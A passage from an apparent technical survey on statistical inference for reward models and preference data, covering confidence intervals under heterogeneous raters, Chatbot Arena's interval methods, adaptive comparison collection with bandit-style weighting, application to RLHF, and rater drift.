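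The interval applies to a pair chosen in advance. If developers pick the top-scoring response out of 16, its score is probably an overestimate, because responses with errors that raise their scores are more likely to be picked.

### Intervals for raters who differ in care

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, derive intervals for raters who share a reward function but differ in how reliably they follow it. A rater with characteristics z, such as age and education, chooses with probability

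$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x,z)=\sigma\big(c(z)\,[\,r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\,]\big).$$

Both the reward and the scale c(z), which the paper calls rationality, are linear in known features. A rater with a large scale is careful, and one with a negative scale tends to pick the worse response.

Because the model multiplies two unknown functions, the loss is no longer convex in all the parameters together, though it is convex in each set when the other is held fixed. The algorithm therefore alternates between small improvements to the reward and small improvements to the scale. Liu and colleagues prove that, from a starting point close enough to the truth and with enough iterations, the estimates are consistent and asymptotically normal. The variance of the reward coefficients is the inverse of

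$$I_{\theta\theta}-I_{\theta\gamma}\,I_{\gamma\gamma}^{-1}\,I_{\gamma\theta},$$

where θ stands for the reward coefficients, γ for the scale coefficients and I for the blocks of the Fisher information matrix. The subtracted term is the information lost because the same data must also estimate how careful raters are.

This is an inverse-information formula, so it is valid only if the model is correct. The reward must be linear in the chosen features, the scale linear in the recorded characteristics, the noise logistic, and the comparisons independent. The model is wrong if raters want different things, rather than only differing in how carefully they read.

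In simulations that met all these conditions, intervals for the parameters covered the true values 95% to 96% of the time with 200, 400 and 600 comparisons. Intervals for the rewards of four particular responses covered the true values slightly less often, 92% to 94% of the time with 200 comparisons and about 95% with 600. The model was correct by design, so these results confirm the mathematics but don't show how the intervals would behave on human data.

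For human data, Liu and colleagues used PRISM, a collection of ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries. They converted the ratings into 42,306 comparisons and took 2,048 fixed features from a small language model, OPT-1.3b. Raters aged 55 to 64 had a scale 0.283 higher than the baseline group, with an interval from 0.277 to 0.289. For fluent English speakers, the increase was 0.009, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.014.

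These intervals are probably too narrow. The analysis treats comparisons as independent, although each person made about 28 and some come from the same prompt. A within-rater correlation of 0.1 would nearly double the standard errors, and the interval for fluent English would then reach zero. The intervals look narrow even for independent data. Each comparison's Fisher information about one of these coefficients is at most a quarter of its squared reward difference. The precision reported for the gender coefficient would therefore require typical reward differences of around 5 or more, but the differences in the paper's two printed examples are 0.02 and 1.55.

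The intervals for reward differences may instead be too wide. Liu and colleagues add the variances of the two rewards and leave out the covariance because two different language models wrote the responses independently. But the uncertainty is in the coefficients, which both rewards share, so most of the error cancels in the difference when the responses have similar features. In the paper's examples, the interval is −1.138 to 1.183 for one pair of film reviews and 0.384 to 2.708 for one pair of cocktail recipes. Both are about 2.32 wide, as one would expect if most of the variance comes from a component that all responses share and that should have cancelled. The paper also gives an upper bound for dependent responses, which is safe but even wider.

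The most practical result concerns picking the best of N candidates. Following Zhu and colleagues' recommendation of pessimism, Liu and colleagues chose the response with the highest lower confidence limit instead of the highest estimated reward. They tested this on 805 prompts with up to 128 candidates each, using a separate reward model as the judge. This gave better responses in 17 of 20 settings. For plain best-of-N, the gain was 0.7% to 2.2%. The results table gives no standard errors, and no people judged the responses, so this is modest evidence that even rough intervals can be useful.

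### How Chatbot Arena computes its intervals

The best-known intervals of this kind are on Chatbot Arena's leaderboard of language models. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines the scores as the values that minimise the expected log-loss when every pair of models is equally likely to meet. This definition does not require Bradley-Terry to be true. The site samples some pairs more often than others, so the fit divides each vote's loss by the probability of sampling that pair.

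The researchers had about 243,000 votes from 90,000 users. They compared sandwich and bootstrap intervals in a simulation and preferred the sandwich intervals, which were narrower in large samples. To rank the models, they built a confidence region for all the scores at once and placed one model above another only if the two models' intervals did not overlap.

The public leaderboard nevertheless used the bootstrap until July 2025. According to the *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025), LMArena, which runs the site, then switched to a closed formula based on the central limit theorem for M-estimators, a class that includes maximum likelihood. The general variance formula for that class is the sandwich. The two methods gave nearly identical intervals, as expected from Buja and colleagues' proof that sandwich estimates are a limiting case of the bootstrap. A separate change in the same update, to the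 weighting of rarely compared models in the fit, made the intervals wider. LMArena has since published Arena-Rank, the code it uses for all its leaderboards.

Since November 2025, Arena, as the company now calls itself, has also shown the range of ranks each model could have, given all the models' score intervals. It treats two models as tied if their rank ranges overlap, which they always do if their score intervals overlap. This is cautious for a single pair. If two scores have equal and independent errors, their 95% intervals separate only when the scores differ by 3.9 standard errors, whereas a 95% test of the difference needs 2.8. The caution is useful across a whole table, since separate 95% intervals for 130 models would miss six or seven of the true scores on average.

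Arena has kept changing its method. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in May 2026 the site began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into comparisons. Voters in these chats favoured the response on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier turns, so Arena added a feature for each bias to the Bradley-Terry fit. The changes logged up to October 2026 do not appear to include clustering the standard errors by user. Users in the 2024 data cast 2.7 votes each on average. If votes were evenly spread across users, a correlation of 0.1 between votes by the same user would add about 8% to the standard errors. The increase would be larger if a few people cast many of the votes.

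Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), says that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased however the site samples its pairs. This is fair if the target is the projection under equal sampling and every pair has some votes, but the scores still may not predict each pair's win rate. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of the site, says that Bradley-Terry provides confidence intervals as long as the model's conditions hold. Sandwich intervals cover the projection even if no set of Bradley-Terry scores reproduces the votes, but they still need independent votes and voters whose standards don't drift.

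In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between the projection and the win rates using 1.8 million Arena votes. They found that voters are more decisive than the scores imply when comparing two similar models, by a factor of 1.37 for two versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes from one generation and 1.12 for other models from one company. They attribute this to voters comparing near-copies on the few details that differ. The scores will therefore understate how a company's new version compares with the old one it improves on, and more votes will only narrow the interval around the understated figure. The win rate in direct votes between the two versions avoids this problem but has a wider interval.

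### Freedman's objection

The statistician David Freedman raised the general form of this problem in 2006. As Gao and Ding summarise it, robust standard errors can describe the large-sample uncertainty of estimates from a wrong model, but they don't show whether the estimated quantity is meaningful. If it isn't, a correct confidence interval for it is of little use.

In the length example, 100,000 independent comparisons give a 95% interval of about 0 ± 0.012 for the length coefficient. The interval is precise, but it describes neither how-to questions, where raters' actual log-odds are +1.39, nor yes-or-no questions, where they are −1.39. Sandwich standard errors don't reveal the problem. Every prediction is 50%, which makes 1 − 2p zero, so the sandwich and usual standard errors are identical.

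Gary King and Margaret Roberts similarly argued that a difference between robust and classical standard errors is a sign that the model needs fixing. Aronow (2016), in *A Note on "How Robust Standard Errors Expose Methodological Problems They Do Not Fix ..."*, replied that this is not true of linear regression in general, because a linear model can describe averages correctly without specifying the variance. The Bradley-Terry model does specify the variance, because a vote has only two outcomes and its probability therefore fixes its variance. Aronow agrees that for such fully specified models, a real difference between the two kinds of standard error indicates misspecification.

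Buja and colleagues answer the broader objection by arguing that a projection is a well-defined property of the data whether or not any model is true, and that analysts can judge separately, case by case, whether it is worth knowing. For preference data it sometimes is, and a sandwich interval for it is then useful. For example, Munos and colleagues showed that if each response has its own score and both responses in a comparison come from the same policy, the projection ranks responses by their average win rate against that policy.

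The defence is weaker for a claim about one particular pair. In the worked example with a 70% win rate, 1,000 independent comparisons give an interval of 57% to 60% for pairs whose feature difference is 1. Clustering would widen the interval, but more data would narrow it again around 58.6%. Freedman's objection therefore becomes stronger as data sets grow, because more data reduces sampling error but not the misfit.

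### What carries over to neural reward models

For a linear reward on fixed features, everything above applies if there are many independent raters and prompts for each coefficient. Reward models often have too few. Liu and colleagues had about 20 comparisons per reward coefficient, while their theorem assumes that the number of coefficients stays fixed as the data grow. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (Yan, 2025) shows that when every item has its own score and the number of items grows, the estimated effects of shared features are still asymptotically normal, but their distribution is not centred on the true effects. Ordinary intervals are then off-centre even though the model is correct, and Yan derives a correction.

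The sandwich formula is harder to apply when developers train the whole network, as most do. Different weights can produce the same rewards, so the curvature matrix has no inverse and the formula doesn't directly apply to the weights. The formula also assumes that the average score is zero at the fitted weights, but training stops before it reaches zero. Applying the formula to the last layer alone leaves out uncertainty about the learned features, because it treats them as known in advance.

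Splitting the data avoids this last problem. Developers can train the network on one part, freeze its features and refit the last layer on the other, keeping each rater and prompt entirely in one part. With enough data in the second part, the sandwich interval is then valid for the projection onto those features. The interval does not measure how much the features would change with other data or another random seed. Retraining the network on resampled sets of raters gives some idea of that, but it takes a lot of compute and has no general guarantee for large networks.

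Intervals for a finished reward model's performance are much easier to compute. Once the network is frozen, its accuracy on fresh comparisons is a simple average, and the clustered formula works however the network was trained. If the model agrees with raters on 70% of 2,000 new comparisons, the usual standard error is 1.0 percentage point. If each rater made 20 of those comparisons and results from the same rater have a correlation of 0.1, the clustered standard error is 1.7 points.

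## What goes wrong when the trained policy chooses the next comparisons?

The confidence intervals in the last section assumed that developers fixed the rule for choosing pairs before collecting votes. In the RLHF loop, earlier votes influence which responses raters compare next. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, this feedback affects the distribution of the estimates but not, in general, the value they approach. If the model is wrong, the feedback can also change that value, so two runs of the same procedure with the same raters can approach different values.

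### With a correct model, every score still has mean zero

Number the comparisons t = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and write $H_{t-1}$ for everything known before comparison t, including all earlier votes. The collection rule may use any of this to choose the next pair. Suppose that a vote depends only on the pair in front of the rater, and that Bradley-Terry is correct with coefficients η*. The expected score of comparison t is then

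$$\mathbb{E}\big[s_t(\eta^*)\mid H_{t-1},\text{pair}\big]=\big(p^*-\sigma(\eta^*\!\cdot\Delta\varphi_t)\big)\,\Delta\varphi_t=0.$$

This holds for every pair, so it doesn't matter why the rule picked a particular pair. Statisticians call a running sum a martingale if its next term always has mean zero given the past. One example is a gambler's winnings in a fair game, where no strategy based on past results yields an expected profit. A law of large numbers also holds for martingales, so the average score at η* still approaches zero. The estimator is therefore consistent, as long as the comparisons keep adding enough information about every coefficient.

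Small samples can still give biased estimates. Suppose A and B are evenly matched, and developers ask for a second vote only if A wins the first. A's observed win rate is 0 half of the time, 50% a quarter of the time and 100% a quarter of the time, so it averages 37.5% instead of 50%. If each vote for A scores 0.5 and each vote for B scores −0.5, the total score is −0.5, 0 or 1 with the same probabilities, so it averages zero. The win rate is biased because it is divided by the number of votes, which depends on the result of the first vote.

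The argument also requires the rule to choose each pair before the vote. If developers discard comparisons after seeing the answers, they change the choice probabilities in the remaining data.

### With a wrong model, the limit depends on the path

When the model is wrong, no coefficients make the expected score zero on every pair. Let $\pi_t$ be the probability of sampling each prompt and pair at step t. The expected score of the next comparison is then zero only at the KL projection under $\pi_t$, which usually changes when $\pi_t$ does. An ordinary fit to all the data approaches the projection under the average of the past sampling probabilities, if that average converges.

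When current scores determine which responses are compared, early votes can have a lasting effect on the ranking. In the earlier cycle, raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 60% of the time. Suppose developers spend 80% of the next comparisons on the responses with the highest and lowest current scores, perhaps because they expect clear verdicts, and 10% on each of the other pairs. If A is at the top and B at the bottom, comparing them most often gives A the highest score and B the lowest again, so they continue to get most of the comparisons. The same happens with B at the top and C at the bottom, and with C at the top and A at the bottom. If all three responses start with equal scores, each outcome is equally likely by symmetry, and early votes determine which one occurs.

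### What the central limit theorem requires

To construct a confidence interval, we also need the distribution of the estimates around their limit. The ordinary central limit theorem gives this distribution for independent data, and a martingale version of the theorem is the usual tool for adaptive data. *Demistifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments* (Bibaut and Kallus, 2024) explains the martingale version for bandit algorithms, which repeatedly choose one of several options, called arms, and observe only the chosen arm's outcome. In a contextual bandit, the algorithm first observes a context, such as a user's age, and can use it to choose an arm.

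Scale the martingale's terms so that their total variance is about 1. The theorem gives a normal limit under two main conditions:

- Negligibility: the largest single term goes to zero as the sample grows, so that no one observation dominates.
- Stable variance: the sum of the squared terms approaches the same fixed number every time the experiment is repeated.

An unstable collection policy violates the stable-variance condition. Bibaut and Kallus give an example with two arms whose outcomes have the same mean and a variance of 1. The algorithm samples them evenly for a short, fixed period, and from then on picks the arm that looked better with probability 1 − ε and the other with probability ε. The analyst estimates the first arm's mean by dividing each of its outcomes by the probability of choosing that arm.

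If both means are zero and ε = 0.1, each later term has a variance of 1/0.9, or about 1.1, when the first arm looked better, and 1/0.1, or 10, when it looked worse. Each case occurs half the time, so across repetitions the estimates follow a mixture of a narrow and a wide bell curve. An interval based on the average variance would almost always cover the true mean in the narrow case, but only about 86% of the time in the wide one.

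Analysts can sometimes fix this by using the variance from their own run. In the same example, the arm's plain average is asymptotically normal when scaled by the arm's actual sample size, because the short early period has almost no effect on the final average. Bibaut and Kallus show that this fails if the exploration period takes up half of the experiment, because the amount of data is then related to the error in the estimate. An arm that is lucky early on gets many more observations, which dilute its luck, while an unlucky arm gets few, so its bad luck stays in the average.

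Very small propensities can violate the negligibility condition. If an algorithm picks an arm with probability of about one over the total sample size, a single weighted observation can be as large as the rest of the sum.

### An experiment in which the policy has two limits

With a wrong model, a standard algorithm can become unstable even if one arm is clearly better. Guo and Xu (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits*, show this in a simulation with two contexts and two arms. The context x is −4 or 1 with equal probability. Arm 0 has a mean reward of 1/2 in both contexts and arm 1 a mean of 1/12, with Gaussian noise added. The algorithm models each arm's reward as a slope times x, with no intercept, so it cannot fit mean rewards that are the same in both contexts.

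The algorithm is LinUCB, which estimates each arm's slope by ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients), adds a bonus for uncertainty, and picks the arm with the highest total. Guo and Xu modified it so that each arm always had at least a 1% chance of being picked. They ran this version and an algorithm that picks each arm with probability 1/2, each 2,500 times for 10,000 steps per run.

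The two possible outcomes can be worked out by hand. Let q be the share of an arm's observations with x = −4, and μ its mean reward. Ignoring the small ridge penalty, least squares gives a slope of

$$\mu\,\frac{-4q+(1-q)}{16q+(1-q)}=\mu\,\frac{1-5q}{1+15q}.$$

Random choice makes q = 1/2 for both arms, which gives the slopes that Guo and Xu treat as the target. Under LinUCB, q depends on the slopes. At x = 1 the arm with the larger slope has the higher predicted reward, and at x = −4 the arm with the smaller slope does. Once the uncertainty bonus has faded, two states are consistent with this rule:

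| | Slope of arm 0 | Slope of arm 1 | Usual choice at x = −4 | Usual choice at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | −0.088 | −0.015 | Either | Either |
| LinUCB, one state | −0.125 | 0.069 | Arm 0 | Arm 1 |
| LinUCB, other state | 0.413 | −0.021 | Arm 1 | Arm 0 |

In each state, LinUCB's choices produce the data that support those choices. For example, if LinUCB picks arm 1 mostly at x = 1, the fitted line, which has to pass through the origin, also passes close to a reward of 1/12 at x = 1, so its slope is positive. The line then predicts a low reward for arm 1 at x = −4, so LinUCB rarely tries it there. In both states, the algorithm picks the worse arm half of the time and earns an average reward of 0.29, the same as choosing at random.

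The simulation matched this analysis. The histogram of arm 1's final slope had two peaks under LinUCB and one under random choice. The probability of choosing arm 1 at x = −4 also had two peaks. Since the algorithm and environment were identical in every run, early noise must have determined where each run ended.

Guo and Xu also estimated arm 1's target slope with inverse-propensity weights, which remove the bias. The weighted estimates were centred on the target under both algorithms, but under LinUCB they were clearly not normally distributed, again because they mix two distributions of different widths. If the noise is large compared with the misfit, the variance of the weighted estimate is about 14 times as high in the state where LinUCB seldom picks arm 1 at x = −4 as in the other state.

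The standard theorem no longer guarantees that an interval computed from a single LinUCB run is valid, and an analyst with one data set can't see the other state. Some of these intervals could still be valid, since a run that settled early might estimate its own variance well.

### How inverse-propensity weighting restores the target

The weighted estimator extends the earlier correction for a fixed sampling rule to propensities that change at every step. Guo and Xu define the target for arm a as the value $\theta_a^*$ that solves

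$$\mathbb{E}\big[g(X,Y(a);\theta_a^*)\big]=0,$$

where Y(a) is the outcome that arm a would produce in context X, and g is the score. For the slope-only model, g = x(y − θx). Their estimator solves the sample version with each observation divided by its propensity:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\mathbf 1\{A_t=a\}}{\pi_t(a\mid X_t,H_{t-1})}\,g(X_t,Y_t;\theta)=0.$$

The indicator $\mathbf 1\{A_t=a\}$ is 1 if the algorithm chose arm a and 0 otherwise. Given the past and the context, it equals 1 with probability $\pi_t(a)$, so the expected term is

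$$\pi_t(a)\times\frac{1}{\pi_t(a)}\times\mathbb{E}\big[g(X_t,Y_t(a);\theta)\mid X_t\big].$$

The propensities cancel, so averaging over contexts gives the equation that defines the target, whatever the policy was at that step. At $\theta_a^*$, the weighted scores again have mean zero given the past, so the martingale argument works even though the model is wrong. Without the weights, a factor of $\pi_t(a)$ remains and gives more influence to contexts where the algorithm is more likely to choose the arm.

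The same algebra applies to a reward model, even though it has one set of coefficients for all pairs. If T(pair) is the comparison distribution that developers care about, they multiply the score of comparison t by $T(\text{pair})/\pi_t(\text{pair})$. In the 60% cycle, if T gives all three pairs equal weight, the fitted rewards approach equality even if the developers keep comparing the top and bottom responses.

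To get a normal distribution as well, Guo and Xu require the inverse propensities to stabilise. There must be a fixed sequence $r_{a,t}$ and a fixed function ρ such that

$$\frac{r_{a,t}}{\pi_t(a\mid X_t,H_{t-1})}-\rho(a,X_t)\;\to\;0,$$

where convergence means that the average absolute difference goes to zero. If every propensity stays above some positive minimum, it is enough that the policy converges to the same fixed policy in every repetition, and r can be set to 1. The sequence r allows the algorithm to sample an inferior arm less and less often, provided it does so on a predictable schedule.

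Define $S_T^2=\sum_{t\le T}1/r_{a,t}$. With this condition and limits on how fast the propensities shrink, the theorem gives

$$\frac{T}{S_T}\,(\hat\theta_a-\theta_a^*)\;\to\;N\big(0,\;J^{-1}\,I\,J^{-\top}\big),$$

where J is the expected derivative of the score and I = E[ρ(a, X)ggᵀ] at the target. This is a sandwich variance with the inverse propensities in the middle. When r = 1, the error shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$. If an arm's propensity falls like $1/\sqrt t$, the error shrinks only like $T^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. The theorem covers propensities that fall like $t^{-\alpha}$ for any α below 1.

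The variance can be estimated without knowing the limiting policy. The estimate of J averages the derivatives, each divided by its propensity, and the estimate of I is

$$\hat I=\frac{1}{S_T^2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\mathbf 1\{A_t=a\}}{\pi_t(a)^2}\,g_t\,g_t^{\top},$$

with each score $g_t$ evaluated at the fitted value. Guo and Xu tested the resulting intervals for misspecified linear models in five simulated environments. With random choice and two stable contextual rules, the 95% intervals covered the target in 93% to 95% of 2,500 runs. With a rule whose exploration faded over time, coverage was a little low in two environments and too high in one.

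The theorem assumes that contexts and potential outcomes come from one fixed distribution, that the number of arms is finite, and that someone recorded the propensities. The target must also be unique, which neural reward models don't generally guarantee.

### Why smooth choice rules are more stable

A contextual algorithm creates a feedback loop because it uses its estimates to make choices, and those choices determine the data for the next estimates. With LinUCB, a tiny change in a slope can switch the preferred arm in a context, whereas a smooth rule would shift its probabilities only slightly.

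Softmax, also known as Boltzmann exploration, is a common smooth rule that picks each arm with probability proportional to exp(score/γ). Raising the temperature γ makes these probabilities more equal. Guo and Xu prove that if γ is high enough and every arm keeps a minimum probability, the ridge estimates converge to a single limit, because each pass through the loop shrinks the difference between any two sets of estimates. The limit is generally not the projection, so the analyst still needs weights.

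In the two-context example, with softmax at a temperature of 1, the only self-consistent slope for arm 1 is −0.013, close but not equal to the target of −0.015. At a temperature of 0.1 with a 1% minimum probability, there are again two self-reinforcing states. Smoothness alone is therefore not enough, and how much smoothness an algorithm needs depends on the environment. In some environments, a sharp rule has no self-consistent state, and the estimates may oscillate.

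The inverse propensities stabilise if the estimates behind the policy converge, every arm keeps a minimum probability, and the choice probabilities are continuous at the limiting estimates for almost every context. A rule that always picks the highest score can meet the continuity condition if exact ties are rare. It fails in the cycle because, after weighting, all three rewards approach the same value. Noise then keeps changing which responses are at the top and bottom, so the propensity of a given pair keeps jumping between 10% and 80%. Under a softmax rule, each pair's propensity would settle at a third.

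Algorithms that ignore the context avoid the misspecified reward model. Guo and Xu prove that three common ones are stable if a single arm has the highest mean and exploration does not decrease too quickly.

Another way to break the loop is to base the policy on a weighted fit. Chen, Lu and Song (2020), in *Statistical Inference for Online Decision-Making*, study an ε-greedy algorithm, which usually picks the arm with the highest predicted reward but picks at random with probability ε. Their weighted least-squares estimates approach the linear projection whatever the algorithm chose earlier, so the policy approaches a single limit. In the two-context example, the weighted slopes would approach −0.088 and −0.015, so the choices could not settle in the state where arm 0 has the larger slope.

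### Stabilising the mean or the variance

Methods for adaptive inference differ mainly in how they weight the data. If an observation of arm a gets weight w, the expected score contains the factor $\pi_t w$ and its variance contains $\pi_t w^2$. Full inverse-propensity weights, w = 1/$\pi_t$, remove the policy from the mean, but the variance then contains $1/\pi_t$. If the weights are $1/\sqrt{\pi_t}$ instead, the policy drops out of the variance and the mean contains $\sqrt{\pi_t}$.

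*Statistical Inference with M-Estimators on Adaptively Collected Data* (Zhang, Janson and Murphy, 2021) uses the square-root weights. Under a correct model, the leftover factor in the mean is harmless because it multiplies zero in every context. The variance then doesn't depend on the adaptive policy, even if the policy keeps changing. In the paper's example, Thompson sampling chooses between two equally good arms, picking each with the probability that it is the best given the data so far. After 1,000 steps, the distribution of the weighted estimates was much closer to a bell curve than that of the unweighted ones. But under a wrong model, the same factor reweights the contexts and changes the target.

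Chen and colleagues study two arms with a linear reward model. If the model is correct, ordinary least squares is asymptotically normal even when ε goes to zero, as long as ε falls more slowly than $1/\sqrt t$. If the model is wrong, they need full weights, and ε must stay above a fixed positive value. The algorithm therefore keeps making some choices at random, which permanently lowers its reward.

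Leiner, Dunn and Ramdas (2026), in *Adaptive Off-Policy Inference for M-Estimators Under Model Misspecification*, allow a wrong model and a policy that never converges. They define the target under a fixed evaluation policy $\pi_e$, such as choosing every arm equally often, and use the full weights $\pi_e/\pi_t$ to keep the mean at zero. They then multiply each score by

$$\hat V_t^{-1/2},$$

where $\hat V_t$ is an estimate of that score's variance given the past. This second adjustment depends only on earlier data and not on the arm chosen at step t, so the mean stays at zero while every term gets roughly the same variance.

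Analysts have to estimate the variance at each step from a single observation, which is difficult. Leiner and colleagues do this by modelling the mean and variance of each arm's outcomes and averaging over contexts from an independent data set, or from a held-out part of the same one. The method also needs bounded weights. In tests on partly simulated data from a study of osteoarthritis patients, it controlled false positives, while existing methods did not achieve their stated coverage when the model was wrong.

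| Method | Wrong model allowed? | Must the policy settle? | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, weighted | Yes | Yes, and their algorithm ensures it | Two arms, ε-greedy, permanent exploration |
| Zhang and colleagues | No | No | Correct model for the outcomes |
| Guo and Xu | Yes | Yes | Inverse propensities must stabilise |
| Leiner and colleagues | Yes | No | Bounded weights and a variance estimate for every step |

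All four need the propensities of the chosen arms. They also assume that the outcome probabilities for a given context and arm stay constant over time, so they do not cover changes in raters' standards.

### Inference from adaptively chosen comparisons

Preference data add a complication because each chosen pair provides information about two items at once. Lu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Online Uncertainty-Aware Preference Learning for Human Feedback*, give each item its own coefficients, so item i has score X·θᵢ in context X. For language models, X could describe the prompt and θᵢ the strengths of model i.

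Lu and colleagues' algorithm has two stages. At step t of the first stage, it compares a random pair with probability $1/t^{\alpha}$. Otherwise, it compares the item with the highest predicted score in that context with a random opponent. In the second stage, it always compares the highest-scoring item with a random opponent. They prove that a corrected version of the maximum likelihood estimate, computed from both stages' data, is asymptotically normal. An important assumption is that every item is the best one in a reasonable share of contexts, so the algorithm keeps collecting data on every item without forced exploration.

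The simulations used ten features and ran for 500 steps, 200 of them in the first stage. One setting had five items and 20 votes per step, and the other had ten items and 50 votes. In both, the coverage of 95% intervals approached 95% as data accumulated. Lu and colleagues also ranked five language models on 100 anatomy questions, with GPT-4 as the judge. After 5,000 steps, GPT-4o mini ranked first, ahead of GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2, with Alpaca and the original LLaMA last.

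The theory requires the contextual Bradley-Terry model to be correct. If it is wrong, the unweighted fit targets a projection that depends on which items the algorithm favoured. Weighting the second-stage data cannot fully correct this, because in each context any pair without the predicted best item has a propensity of zero.

In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (November 2026) allow the Bradley-Terry model to be wrong. They estimate the projection that gives equal weight to every pair of language models. They apply Guo and Xu's weights to human votes and add an AI judge's predictions on prompts that no person has rated. They correct for the judge's bias using the weighted differences between its predictions and the human votes. A tuning parameter reduces the judge's influence if its predictions are poor. Their theorem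 requires the pair-selection policy to converge and every pair to keep a minimum probability of being selected.

The experiment tested the method on ten language models. Each trial used 10,000 human votes, simulated by a separate reward model, and 30,000 further prompts. Under each of four rules for collecting comparisons, one comparison in ten was between a random pair of models. The table gives the lowest coverage among the 90% intervals for the 45 score differences between models, over 1,000 trials.

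| How the rule chose the other pairs | Human votes, unweighted | Human votes, weighted | Weighted votes plus AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only among the top five models | 40% | 88% | 88% |
| Mostly models with close scores | 50% | 87% | 88% |
| Where another vote reduces uncertainty most | 88% | 88% | 87% |
| More often from the top 30% of models | 72% | 88% | 88% |

Coverage slightly below 90% is unsurprising for the worst of 45 intervals. The unweighted method did well only under the third rule, which spread comparisons almost evenly. Under every rule, intervals based on the AI judge alone covered none of the 1,000 true values for at least one difference. Adding the judge to the weighted votes reduced the mean squared error by 30% to 36%.

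Adaptive collection can be worth this extra work. In a smaller test with 200 trials, the researchers could certify the best model from weighted human votes in 38% of trials when pairs were random, and in 52% when the rule concentrated on models that might still be the best. With the AI judge, the figure rose to 74%.

Sargent and colleagues also prove a limit on how far a judge can replace people. If votes on a pair are noisy and the pair's propensity goes to zero, no well-behaved estimator of its win rate has error that shrinks at the rate $1/\sqrt T$. Estimators may still converge at a slower rate, as Guo and Xu's theorem allows.

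These results are about ranking finished language models. A leaderboard draws each comparison from a short list of model pairs and can record the probability of drawing it. Recording that probability is much harder when a language model writes the responses to be compared.

### How much carries over to a language model in training?

Two of the arguments apply unchanged to free text. If the reward model is correct, the scores have mean zero however the policy generated the responses. If the propensities are known and cover everything the target covers, weighting cancels them exactly. The normality and stability guarantees are theorems about bandits and apply only by analogy to a language model trained on its own comparisons.

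The most basic obstacle is the number of possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{940}$ responses of 200 tokens, so the minimum probability of a response can be at most about $10^{-940}$. The bandit theorem would technically apply, but only to samples too large to collect. Almost none of the possible responses will appear in the data. Even a 200-token response whose tokens each had a probability of 70% would have a propensity of only about $10^{-31}$.

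Tiny propensities are harmless if the target policy gives the same response a similarly tiny probability, because the weight depends only on the ratio of the two. Developers can therefore hope to correct for very small changes in the policy, but not to estimate a projection that weights all possible responses equally.

The recorded probability must also match how the developers sampled responses. Many systems exclude unlikely tokens at each step, which gives some responses a probability of zero. Weighting can't recover those responses, and dividing by the model's original probabilities would give the wrong weights for the rest.

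Selection changes the propensities further. Suppose developers draw 16 candidates and send the one with the highest score to raters, as Anthropic's developers did in 2022. If a response has probability π(y) and scores higher than a share u of the policy's responses, its chance of selection is approximately

$$16\,\pi(y)\,u^{15}.$$

If developers send raters only the highest-scoring of 16 sampled responses, a response at the 90th percentile of scores reaches raters 3.3 times as often as under plain sampling, and one at the median 1/2,048 as often. Developers could correct for this if they kept the scores of all the candidates, but not if an unrecorded filter had removed duplicates or unsafe text. If raters can skip pairs they find hard to judge, whether a vote is missing may depend on what the vote would have been, and recording the exact probability that each pair was shown would not correct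 that.

A more practical approach is to randomise a choice with few options. For example, developers could draw 16 candidates, treat them as part of the context, and choose one of the 120 possible pairs. If they pick a pair at random 20% of the time and use any adaptive rule otherwise, each pair has at least a 1/600 chance of being chosen. Reweighting the data as if all 120 pairs were equally likely then never requires a weight above 5. This reweighting removes the effect of the selection rule, but not the effect of the policy that generated the candidates. Guo and Xu's theorem assumes that all contexts come from one distribution, so that policy would have to stay fixed for the theorem to apply.

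Their result on smooth rules also suggests that a strong KL penalty should make the loop more stable. The policy that exactly maximises reward under this penalty gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x)·exp(r(x, y)/β), which is a softmax with temperature β. Always selecting the top candidate is closer to the sharp rule in LinUCB. The proof does not cover this setting, because it assumes a short list of actions, linear scores and a minimum probability for each action.

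RLHF data usually come in a few large batches, which makes inference within a single batch easier. If the policy and the selection rule stay fixed during a batch, its comparisons can be treated as independent given the earlier batches, apart from shared raters and prompts. For a linear reward on features fixed beforehand, the clustered sandwich interval then covers the projection for that batch's responses. But the next batch has a different projection, and an unweighted fit to the pooled batches targets a mixture that depends on the earlier votes.

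## What happens when the raters change?

Rater drift is a change over time in the probability that raters prefer one response to another, when the prompt and both responses stay the same. The methods described so far assume there is no drift. If there is, no single set of choice probabilities exists to estimate, and a model fitted to several months of votes estimates a mixture of the probabilities from that period.

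### Separating rater drift from other changes

Votes can also change because the prompts or responses change. *Learning Deployable Causal Action Geometry under Temporal Non-Stationarity* (2026) separates the sources of change by splitting the distribution of the data into factors. For comparisons from period t, the split is

$$p_t(x,\text{pair},\text{vote})=p_t(x)\;p_t(\text{pair}\mid x)\;p_t(\text{vote}\mid x,\text{pair}).$$

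The factor $p_t(x)$ changes when users ask different questions, and $p_t(\text{pair}\mid x)$ changes when a new policy writes the responses or developers select them differently. Rater drift is a change in $p_t(\text{vote}\mid x,\text{pair})$.

A change in who does the rating can look like a change in preferences. Suppose programmers pick the shorter of two answers 80% of the time and everyone else picks it 40% of the time. If the share of programmers rises from a quarter to three quarters, the shorter answer's overall share of votes rises from 50% to 70%, although nobody has changed their mind. Developers who recorded who cast each vote can reweight the votes to a fixed mix of raters. Reweighting doesn't help if individual raters' preferences have changed.

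Noise can also look like change within an individual. As with disagreement between raters, repeated questions distinguish the two. If a rater picks A with probability p₁ in one session and p₂ in another, and answers independently each time, then

$$\text{disagreement between sessions}\;-\;\text{average disagreement within a session}\;=\;(p_1-p_2)^2.$$

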